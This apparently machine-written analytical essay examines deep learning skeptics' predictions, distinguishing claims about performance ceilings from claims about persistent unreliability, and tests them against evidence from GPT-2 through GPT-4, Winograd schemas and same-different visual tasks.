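# Deep learning skeptics' predictions: claims about performance limits and claims about unreliability

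## The skeptics, their objections and the pattern to be tested

Deep learning is a way to build software by fitting a large network of simple numerical units to examples, instead of writing rules by hand. It has dominated artificial intelligence research since 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to set a new record on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs. Almost from the start, some researchers have publicly argued that the method has limits and predicted where they lie.

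Skeptics have made two kinds of prediction about deep learning. A *ceiling claim* is a prediction that a class of learned systems will not reach a stated level of performance. A *tail claim* is a prediction that such systems will keep failing on rare, hostile or multi-step cases, however good their average performance. The "tail" is the thin end of a statistical distribution, where the unusual cases are. The pattern to be tested is that, since 2012, ever larger systems have exceeded the limits predicted in ceiling claims but kept failing in the ways predicted in tail claims. This pattern may be false, or true for uninteresting reasons. Testing it requires some background on how these systems learn and on who predicted what.

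### Training, scale and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes the standard arrangement: input units stand for things like pixels or words, output units stand for answers, and layers of hidden units lie between them. During training, a program feeds the network an input, compares the output with the correct answer and computes a penalty, the loss. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and a procedure called gradient descent then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it. Over $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the quantity that goes down is a mean:

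$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Language models learn in the same way, except that the correct answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text, so nobody has to label anything. Because the loss is a mean, a type of input that makes up one example in a thousand barely affects it unless the errors on that type are enormous. A classifier that gets every example of that type wrong and everything else right is still 99.9 percent accurate. Manning's *The future of AI*, a chapter in a deep learning textbook, argues that these models are both easy to enlarge and poor at handling novelty because they are big curves fitted to large datasets.

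Scale means more parameters, training data and training computation, with the general method unchanged. Krizhevsky's 2012 network had 60 million parameters and learned from roughly a million images. LeCun, in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, said that language models typically had between 1 billion and 500 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens or more. The upper figure is about 8,000 times the 2012 one, though the comparison is loose because the two kinds of network do different jobs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reason for building larger models. They reported "scaling laws", regular curves along which a language model's prediction error falls as the model, the data and the computation grow. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, objected that such curves are observations that might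 stop holding, and that predicting words is different from comprehending them. The curves also describe average prediction error, so they don't give the rate at which a model will fail on a particular unusual input. This limitation matters more for the tail claims than Marcus's two objections do.

The field measures performance with benchmarks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a benchmark as a test set of inputs with known correct outcomes, on which anyone can run a system and score its responses. Because everyone uses the same fixed set, results are comparable and easy to repeat. The main score is usually the share of correct answers, which is another average, this time over whatever inputs the makers of the test chose. If a system scores 95 percent, the other 5 percent could be scattered mistakes or one entire type of question that it always gets wrong. Chollet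 also warns that people who optimize for one number find shortcuts, and that winning entries in machine learning contests are often too specialized to use on the real version of the problem.

### Who objected, and to what

Marcus is the most persistent of the critics. He was a professor of psychology at New York University and had directed Uber's AI laboratory when MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) introduced his critique to a wider public. His central objection, that neural networks fail to generalize beyond their training examples, predates modern deep learning. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but no odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. Every training number had ended in a binary 0, and the networks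 had not learned a general rule for copying that they could apply to a final 1. In 2018 Marcus argued that the same limitation caused many of the problems with the far larger networks of the day, including their need for large amounts of data and the ease with which people could fool them.

He listed ten such problems, and nine of the headings contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the deep learning of 2018. The list led him to forecast that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems.

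Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university and Marcus's frequent co-author, works on common sense. He and Marcus collected questions that people can answer without any training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. When they tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they described a thirsty person who absentmindedly adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. When later models got such examples right, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that fixing a published example, which is presumably in the training data by then, is different from fixing the class of errors it came from. That is a fair point, but it makes his objection harder to refute, because someone now has to say how large the class is and how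 to draw new examples from it.

Brenden Lake, also at New York University, and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook's AI research laboratory, asked a narrower question. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", understands "dax twice" at once. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, can do the same. Lake and Baroni built a miniature language of 20,910 commands, such as "jump around left", each of which translates into a sequence of actions. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network translated 99.8 percent of them correctly. When they instead held back the commands that needed the longest action sequences, the best network translated 20.8 percent correctly, although it had seen every word in training.

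François Chollet, who was at Google, argued that a system's score on a given task reveals little about its intelligence, because an experimenter with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge can "buy" any level of skill. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he released a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. Earlier, in The Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning*, he had argued that models that only recognize patterns achieve "local" generalization, to cases near their training data, and that the field needed models capable of "extreme" generalization. In December 2017, in a remark that Marcus printed at the head of his paper, Chollet said that vision and speech were already in "diminishing returns territory".

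Yann LeCun comes from inside the method. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to develop a different kind of model at his startup, AMI, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported. His objection is to language models that produce text one token after another. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun stated flatly that they "can not approach human-level intelligence". He also gave an argument about errors. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

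$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At $e = 0.01$ that is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. LeCun has not changed his position. He repeated the argument's conclusion, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (2025), and in September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that such models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

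Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, directed MIT's AI laboratory and then its successor for a decade (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). His complaint is about timetables. On January 1, 2018 he published a table of dated predictions on driverless cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. As he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, NET means "no earlier than" a year, BY means "by" a year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime". For example, he gives three dates for a robot that can find its way around almost any American home: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that he was forecasting several different speeds, including those of research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment, and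 that people go wrong by assuming they are all the same. Many of his entries therefore don't fit neatly as claims about either performance limits or unreliability, since a product can be late because it lacks ability, reliability or buyers.

None of these people rejects machine learning, and several make their living from it. Chollet wrote Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. The architecture LeCun proposes in place of language models is itself a trained network. Lake and Baroni later trained a network that they offer as evidence that neural networks can combine parts systematically after all, though *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) disputes this. Marcus founded a machine learning company and wants hybrids, in which neural networks work together with programs that manipulate explicit symbols. He also insists that AGI will come, "just not soon". Each of them doubts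 a particular method, a particular inference, or a date, so a success by some other method does not refute the doubt.

These skeptics are not independent of one another. Marcus thanked Davis and Chollet for comments on his 2018 paper and cited Lake and Baroni in it, and Marcus and Brooks both list Robust AI among the companies they founded. LeCun is the exception, as he and Marcus have criticized each other for years. They are also not the only skeptics. Marcus once named fifteen other skeptics of language models, including Davis and the linguist Emily Bender. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Infobae cites, 76 percent of 475 specialists thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence.

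### Two claims in one essay

In a March 2022 essay in Nautilus, Marcus made claims about both the performance limits and the unreliability of deep learning. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". With radiology and driverless cars in mind, he also wrote: "When a single error can cost a life, it's just not good enough."

The remark about scaling limits concerns how far performance rises as models grow, and a much larger model with much better scores would be evidence against it. The remark about fatal errors concerns what Marcus calls "outliers", cases unlike anything in the training data. His example is a Tesla in self-driving mode that recognized neither a person standing in the middle of the road nor the stop sign the person was holding up, so the human driver had to take over. Better average scores would not resolve this problem. Marcus is quite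 happy with a phone that finds his rabbit photographs but sometimes mixes up his two children's baby pictures, because those mistakes don't matter.

Both remarks are imprecise. The one about scaling is hedged with "may" and names no level that models will fail to reach. Anyone judging whether it was right has to find a more precise claim elsewhere, perhaps in the essay's title or in a later interview with Communications of the ACM, in which Marcus described the essay as being about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That description is much firmer than the original sentence. The remark about fatal errors gives no error rate at which a system would become good enough, and human drivers and radiologists make fatal errors too. The essay also groups toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense together as measures on which, by Marcus's account, scaling had begun to falter. Careful readers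 could disagree about which of these concern performance limits and which concern unreliability.

### The four premises

The tempting summary is really four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Most ceiling claims fell. Learned systems reached the levels that skeptics had placed out of reach.
2. Scale was the main cause. More parameters, data and computation did most of the work, with the general method unchanged.
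3. Most tail claims still stand. Systems with much better averages go on failing on rare, hostile or multi-step cases.
4. Wording, revised tests and selection do not produce the difference between the two records.

The following sections test each premise in turn. The word "most" in premises 1 and 3 implies a count, but nobody keeps a full record of skeptics' predictions. Brooks's table is unusual because he fixed the entries and dates in advance. Nearly all the other predictions come from essays, slides and interviews, and people may well remember a bold "never" because it failed.

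Premise 2 is a causal claim, and companies changed a lot besides the size of their models as those models grew. Infobae reports that Marcus contends companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023, which is roughly what he had asked for. If new methods produced most of the improvement, a system that exceeds a predicted limit could still support the skeptic who said the old method would not reach that level.

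Premise 4 could make the whole idea fail even if the other three are true. A prediction that machines will never do a certain thing can be refuted quickly, but a prediction that some errors will remain, with no rate given, is almost impossible to refute. Many present-tense claims fall between the two, such as Marcus's remark in *Three baffling claims about AI and machine learning in four days* that "we don't know how to build machines that can read tax codes". He was describing the situation in 2022, when he wrote it, so the remark counts as a ceiling claim only if the reader also takes it as a forecast.

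## What each kind of claim asserts and what would refute it

Scoring a remark like Marcus's about tax codes requires details he left out, such as a test, a pass mark and a date. Once these are added, most predictions about deep learning take one of three forms. Let $M$ be a class of systems, such as language models working without other software, and let $D$ be a distribution, a fixed rule for drawing test questions at random.

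- A *ceiling claim*: no system in $M$ will score above $c$ on $D$ (optionally, before a date $T$).
- A *weak tail claim*: every system in $M$ will still fail on some inputs.
- A *strong tail claim*: when someone picks inputs by a named method, even the best system in $M$ will fail on more than a share $d$ of them at date $T$.

"Chatbots will always make things up" is a weak tail claim. A strong one, to invent an example, is that ten hired testers, given an hour each, will extract a secret password from the best chatbot of December 2027 in more than 5 percent of their attempts.

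Ceiling claims are about average error, which is the probability that a system $f$ gets a randomly drawn input $x$ wrong:

$$e = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big]$$

The score is then $1-e$. Tail claims are often about the worst case instead:

$$w = \max_{x \in A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of inputs that the rules allow, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. So $w$ is 1 if the system gets even one allowed input wrong, however rare that input is. Other tail claims concern long runs of correct answers. The chance of $k$ correct answers in a row is $(1-e)^k$, as in LeCun's argument about tokens.

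If $e$ is 0.0001, the system scores 99.99 percent on $D$, but its worst-case error is 1 if any of its failures lies in $A$. Its chance of getting 10,000 answers in a row right is only about 37 percent. The formula assumes independent errors, which is safe when the questions are separate random draws but doubtful within one long answer, as Miranda objected to LeCun.

### The asymmetry

One system that scores above $c$ on $D$ refutes a ceiling claim, even if every other system falls short. One wrong answer confirms a weak tail claim, but to refute it, someone would have to show that a system makes no mistakes on any input, and open-ended text has too many possible inputs to check.

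A weak tail claim remains true despite almost any progress, especially for a product with millions of users, because even rare errors become likely over enough questions. A system that is right 99 percent of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99 percent, of making at least one error in 1,000 independent questions. Cutting its error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent, lowers that probability to about 10 percent, but over 100,000 questions it is again above 99.99 percent. Comparing weak tail claims that held up with ceiling claims that failed would therefore prove very little. Only strong tail claims make a fair comparison, since they can also turn out false.

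Some weak tail claims are theorems. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) offers a proof that every computable language model will hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompting. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood, but in the proof it means any failure to reproduce the output of a fixed function that serves as the truth. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a somewhat stronger version, in which a single such function makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The method is a diagonal argument. Every possible language model could in principle be listed, so one can construct a truth that contradicts each model on the list on at least one input.

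Suzuki and colleagues proved that the probability of hallucination can nevertheless come arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, suppose that inputs of exactly $n$ characters turn up with probability $2^{-n}$. A model that gets every input longer than 20 characters wrong is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but such inputs turn up only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the theorem. That seems right, although their result assumes data of sufficient quality and quantity, they don't establish that any real dataset qualifies, and neither theorem gives a failure rate for an actual model.

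One example can also refute a sweeping claim made by an optimist about AI. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of the following year, and Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet against it. Marcus pointed out in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he could win by producing one piece of intellectual work that the best humans can do and AI can't.

The rule that one success refutes a claim about a performance limit also needs a qualification, because one correct answer doesn't show how often the model succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance that a model is right on a single attempt, from capability, whether a correct answer is among the responses it can realistically produce. If the chance per attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With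 $p$ at 1 percent and 100 attempts, that is about 63 percent. It would be accurate to report either that this model can solve the problem or that it almost never does on a single attempt.

A run of failures is similarly inconclusive, because the ability could still be there at a low rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which tries to separate stable abilities from lucky guesses, uses the rule that after zero successes in $K$ attempts, the true success rate is below roughly $3/K$, with 95 percent confidence. For 128 attempts, that limit is about 2.3 percent.

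The same rule gives the number of trials needed to refute a strong tail claim. If the claimed failure rate is 10 percent, about 30 random trials without a failure are enough to reject it. If the claimed rate is one in a million, it takes about three million. The rule doesn't work for attackers, because their failure to find an error this year puts no limit on what later attackers will find.

### Is reliability just a higher bar?

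A good objection to separating the two kinds of claim is that a tail claim can be restated as a ceiling claim. "The failure rate on $D$ will exceed $d$" means the same as "no system will score above $1-d$ on $D$", so a tail claim with $d$ at 0.1 percent would be a ceiling claim with the bar at 99.9 percent. If the two kinds differ only in where the bar is set, ceiling claims were refuted first because their bars were lower, and tail claims will be refuted when systems improve further. Marcus's own definition of AGI, in his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, encourages this reading. He asks for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", as though the two belonged on one scale.

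The reply is that the two kinds of claim involve different ways of choosing inputs. A score on $D$ measures performance on random questions, whereas an attacker studies the system and needs to find only one question it gets wrong. Raising the score from 99 to 99.99 percent removes most of the failures that random testing would hit, but $w$ stays at 1 until the last failure in $A$ is gone. You could also treat the attacker's choices as a distribution and set a ceiling on that, but the distribution would change with every system the attacker studied, so it would no longer be a fixed test.

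Testing a model several times on each task can show whether it has lost abilities or become unreliable, even when the overall success rate is the same. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. In one kind of decline, the model loses three abilities, so it solves six tasks every time and four never. In another, it still solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four attempts. Either decline can produce an overall success rate of 60 percent. After the first, a user could learn which tasks not to give the model, but after the second, the user would have to check all of its work.

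In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) generalize this position. They define reliability through consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures, and they hold that all four are independent of raw capability, so a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. They measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times and recording its success rate, $p$. The task's consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, and the overall measure is the mean over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always or never solves it, and 0 if the system solves it half the time. Among the models they tested, smaller ones often had equal or higher consistency than larger ones, which is hard to explain if reliability and capability are the same thing.

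But they acknowledge the objection that enough capability would make reliability redundant, and their formula partly supports it. At 90 percent accuracy, consistency can range from 0.64, if the system succeeds at each task nine times in ten, to 1, if the failures all fall on the same tasks. At 99 percent accuracy, the lowest possible value is about 0.96, and a perfect system is perfectly consistent by definition. Systems with the same middling accuracy can therefore differ widely in consistency, but near-perfect accuracy guarantees high consistency.

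The objection is correct for rare errors in ordinary use, when the questions come from $D$ and the system gets one attempt at each, because a low failure rate is then the same thing as a high score. It is partly correct for multi-step tasks, where better average performance helps a lot. If the steps are independent, cutting the error per step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the chance of 1,000 correct steps from about 0.004 percent to 37 percent. The objection fails for hostile inputs. Some tail claims therefore differ from ceiling claims in kind, and others only in degree. Tail claims about attackers are the cleanest test of whether the distinction matters.

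### Sorting the hard cases

Skeptics' predictions rarely fit neatly into one kind or the other. The safest way to sort them is to decide what evidence would refute each one before looking at the outcome. Otherwise it is easy to classify every failed prediction as a claim about performance limits and every surviving one as a claim about unreliability.

**"Cannot multiply large numbers"** is a ceiling claim if it specifies the length of the numbers. $D$ can be random pairs of five-digit numbers, and the mean score on them determines whether the claim is true. Without a fixed length, a skeptic can always choose longer numbers, and the statement becomes a weak tail claim. An expert interviewed by the University of Waterloo described such a moving limit, saying that a newer ChatGPT model handled longer numbers than GPT-4o, which had struggled with four digits, but that multiplication was still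 a major flaw.

Whether a result refutes the claim also depends on the pass mark $c$. Marcus's *Math is hard* discusses MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85 percent of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5 percent for ChatGPT, and did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus replied that 70 percent would be great for free throws in basketball but is terrible for multiplication, where a pocket calculator gets 100 percent. MathGLM refutes the claim if $c$ is 50 percent but not if $c$ is 99.9 percent.

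The claim also depends on $M$, the class of models it covers. In Computational Complexity's *Why Can't Little Chatty Do Math* (2023), ChatGPT gave a wrong product but also wrote a program to do the multiplication, and the program gave the right answer when the blogger ran it. A language model that can run its own programs would pass a multiplication test, but that wouldn't refute a claim about the network alone. The class can also be much narrower than the headline suggests. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models that scored below 1 percent on four-digit multiplication, but these had two to twelve layers and were trained with standard fine-tuning, so the result doesn't extend to all networks and training methods.

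**"Cannot write 10,000 lines of bug-free code"** is better treated as a tail claim than a ceiling claim, despite the word "cannot". Marcus's original prediction, in the letter to Musk, was that no AI in 2029 would "reliably construct bug-free code" longer than 10,000 lines, working only from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries would not count. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) repeated the criterion in Fortune, and Marcus used it again in a later bet.

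The word "reliably" makes this prediction a claim about unreliability, so one flawless program would not refute it. A system that writes each line well could still produce a program with a bug somewhere. If bugs occurred independently in each line, even a 50 percent chance of a clean 10,000-line program would require fewer than one buggy line in about 14,000. The prediction is nearly a strong tail claim because it has a date and a rough way of choosing inputs. But it lacks a failure rate, since "reliably" could mean half the time or 99 times in 100. It also lacks a practical way to establish that 10,000 lines contain no bugs, since a program can pass every test and still have some.

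**"Will never drive safely"** is also a tail claim, because cars already cope with ordinary traffic and the dispute is about unusual events. In the same letter, Marcus explained that developers have lots of data on everyday situations and very little on rare ones, so progress on the everyday ones is misleading. The prediction can't be confirmed because "never" sets no deadline, and it can't be refuted unless "safely" is defined by a crash rate, since any new crash could be counted in its favor. If "safely" meant fewer than one serious crash per million miles, about three million representative miles without one would be good evidence against the prediction. "Never" is also stronger than what Marcus wrote. He told Musk that he didn't consider outliers "a literally unsolvable problem", only one with no known robust solution, and his guarantee that Tesla would not ship a car that could drive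 itself anywhere applied only to that year and the next.

The claim that a system **"does not understand"** is about what goes on inside the system, so it belongs in neither group. Neither a score of 100 percent nor the presence of mistakes would show whether it is true.

### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone examines such claims in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics. Competence is the knowledge a creature or system has, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Conversely, a system can perform well without competence if it produces the right behavior for the wrong reasons.

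Psychologists try to tell whether a failure comes from a lack of competence or from some other obstacle by removing the obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor motor control. They stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall. Sometimes removing the obstacle confirms the lack of competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

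Firestone applied the same treatment to image classifiers. Some networks confidently label a pattern of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such lists too, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so the strange answers came partly from the restricted choice of labels.

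A skeptic who infers a lack of understanding from errors has to rule out the possibility that the system understands the rule but slips in applying it. Marcus argued in an essay on multiplication that language models "don't truly understand multiplication", and his best evidence was that accuracy declined as problems moved away from the training examples. A University of Waterloo expert reasoned that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones. This decline is more informative than an error count alone, though people also get worse at long calculations. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus conceded that many humans make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it has eight discs. The shortest solution has 255 moves, and a person who understands the rule can still slip on one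 of them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work in which the incidental demands of a task hid abilities that language models had.

Firestone found one failure he thought was genuine. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, to tell whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine did little or no better than guessing. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Neither limited eyesight nor the choice of labels seemed to explain this, and Firestone compared these networks to Nim. He allowed that some other test might reveal the ability.

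A different way of training overcame the failure that Kim and colleagues had reported. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, including Lake, first repeated the failure: a convolutional network that started from random parameters stayed at chance on pairs of squiggles. They then trained a network of the same design that had already learned to match images with captions, and it got 97.7 percent right on squiggles it had never seen. Kim and colleagues had therefore found a limit of networks trained from scratch, and their claim of a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks was too broad.

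Even these high scores don't show whether a network has the general concept of sameness. Tartaglini and colleagues trained copies of a second design, a vision transformer, on different kinds of pictures. When tested on photographs of objects, the copy trained on photographs did slightly better than the copy trained on squiggles, scoring 100 percent against 96.7. But when tested on squiggles, the copy trained on photographs scored 50 percent, which is what guessing gives, while the copy trained on squiggles scored 99.6.

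## Claims that a performance level was out of reach

Kim and colleagues had a fixed task and knew what score guessing would give. Skeptics of language models have more often published lists of questions that the latest model got wrong, without setting a pass mark or a date. Such a list is evidence about one model, and the skeptics have often been vague about whether they expected later models of the same kind to fail too.

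### Test questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Marcus tested GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. The model, which OpenAI had announced the year before, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Marcus praised its fluency, then prompted it with the beginnings of simple stories. When someone put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It matched Athens, Rome and Shanghai with the right languages, but wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. It got about 20.6 percent right on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced a month earlier.

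Marcus concluded that the attempt to get intelligence from data alone, with almost no built-in knowledge, had had every advantage and that "thus far it hasn't worked". This describes only the results up to then. But he also wrote that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, which suggests, though he didn't say so, that he expected bigger versions to have the same trouble.

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), published that August, presented six of its failures. In one, GPT-3 continued a story about someone drinking cranberry juice mixed with grape juice by saying that the drinker died. In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and in GPT-3's continuation the owner sawed the door in half. A third used a story from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which Penny tells Janet not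 to buy Jack a top because he already has one. The story should continue with Jack making Janet take the top back, but GPT-3 wrote, "He will get a top." Marcus and Davis wrote that this example "remains outside the scope of AI natural-language technology", which was a statement about the technology of 2020. Their general conclusion, that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence", is closer to a claim about unreliability.

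The six failures came from a longer list, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The list contains 157 runs of about 80 prompts, most of which they tried at two settings of the model. By their count, GPT-3 succeeded in 71 runs, failed in 70 and gave a flawed answer in 16. These counts don't estimate how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions because, as Marcus and Davis explained, they wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably.

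Some of the failures also depended on how the question was asked. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 gave good answers to Marcus's GPT-2 questions when the prompt addressed them to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who always answered correctly. Marcus and Davis had themselves found that GPT-3 called the juice mixture safe when they turned the story into a multiple-choice question. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on the model, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

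The blogger Scott Alexander drew the opposite lesson from these lists in *My Bet* (2022), concluding that if you don't like an AI's performance, you should wait a year or two. He gave the published prompts to a later version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them, and 4.5 of the six that GPT-3 had failed, counting one answer as half right. He also tried a similar question alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts, to check that OpenAI hadn't just trained the model on Marcus's examples. The model still got Charniak's story wrong ("He will like a bottom").

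Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only a model's failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They ran 80 prompts from their original set on the later model and counted 40 successes, or 50 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2020. The later model was less prone to bizarre tangents, but it got some questions wrong that the earlier one had answered correctly. For example, when asked how many frogs remain on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

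The rerun is better evidence than Alexander's, but weaker than it looks. With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about half the time, so the data are consistent with both no improvement and a 15-point improvement. However, Marcus and Davis had chosen the prompts to trip up the old model, which should have made the new one look better by comparison.

Neither side had a human baseline until Alexander asked a five-year-old some of the same questions. The child got 73 percent right and GPT-3 got 63 percent.

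The psychologist Steven Pinker made a forecast, which the original lists had not done. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered all 15 prompts that Alexander had used, including Charniak's story. Readers objected that OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on such famous examples. One reader reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers.

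Pinker's doubt about the published examples was therefore proved wrong within a year. Even if the 15 prompts were a random sample of the class of errors they represented, 15 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20 percent. By then Marcus had moved to a claim that was easier to defend. In 2022 he offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about whether such failures would keep becoming less common, and Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that some deep learning model would make few or no embarrassing errors of practical reasoning before 2030.

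### Pronouns, a pushed table and nonsense questions

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun whose reference changes when one word changes. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Because grammar doesn't determine the answer, Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued in 2012 that a machine that got such questions right would very probably be thinking. They claimed that no system would pass without something like human common sense, but they did not predict that learned systems would fail.

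By 2019 several language models with extra training on Winograd-style sentences had exceeded 90 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern accepted the result and helped to write a 2023 paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, had already mentioned trying some of the schemas on GPT-3 and being confident that it would do well. Hardly anyone believed that the 2019 models had common sense. If they lacked it, the skeptics could still be right about the models, but they were wrong to think that passing the test required common sense.

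LeCun made a much bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. This was a specific forecast that models trained on text would fail at this kind of question, however large they became. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a year after the podcast, GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions.

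Two possible defenses of LeCun's claim don't help much. One is that GPT-4 could take images as input, so it may not belong to the class he meant. The other is that, after the podcast, at least one text explained the example, because the transcript did. His argument depended on the whole body of human writing lacking the information, but people often write about things sliding off carts and trays. His broader view, that text is a poor source of physical skill, doesn't depend on this example.

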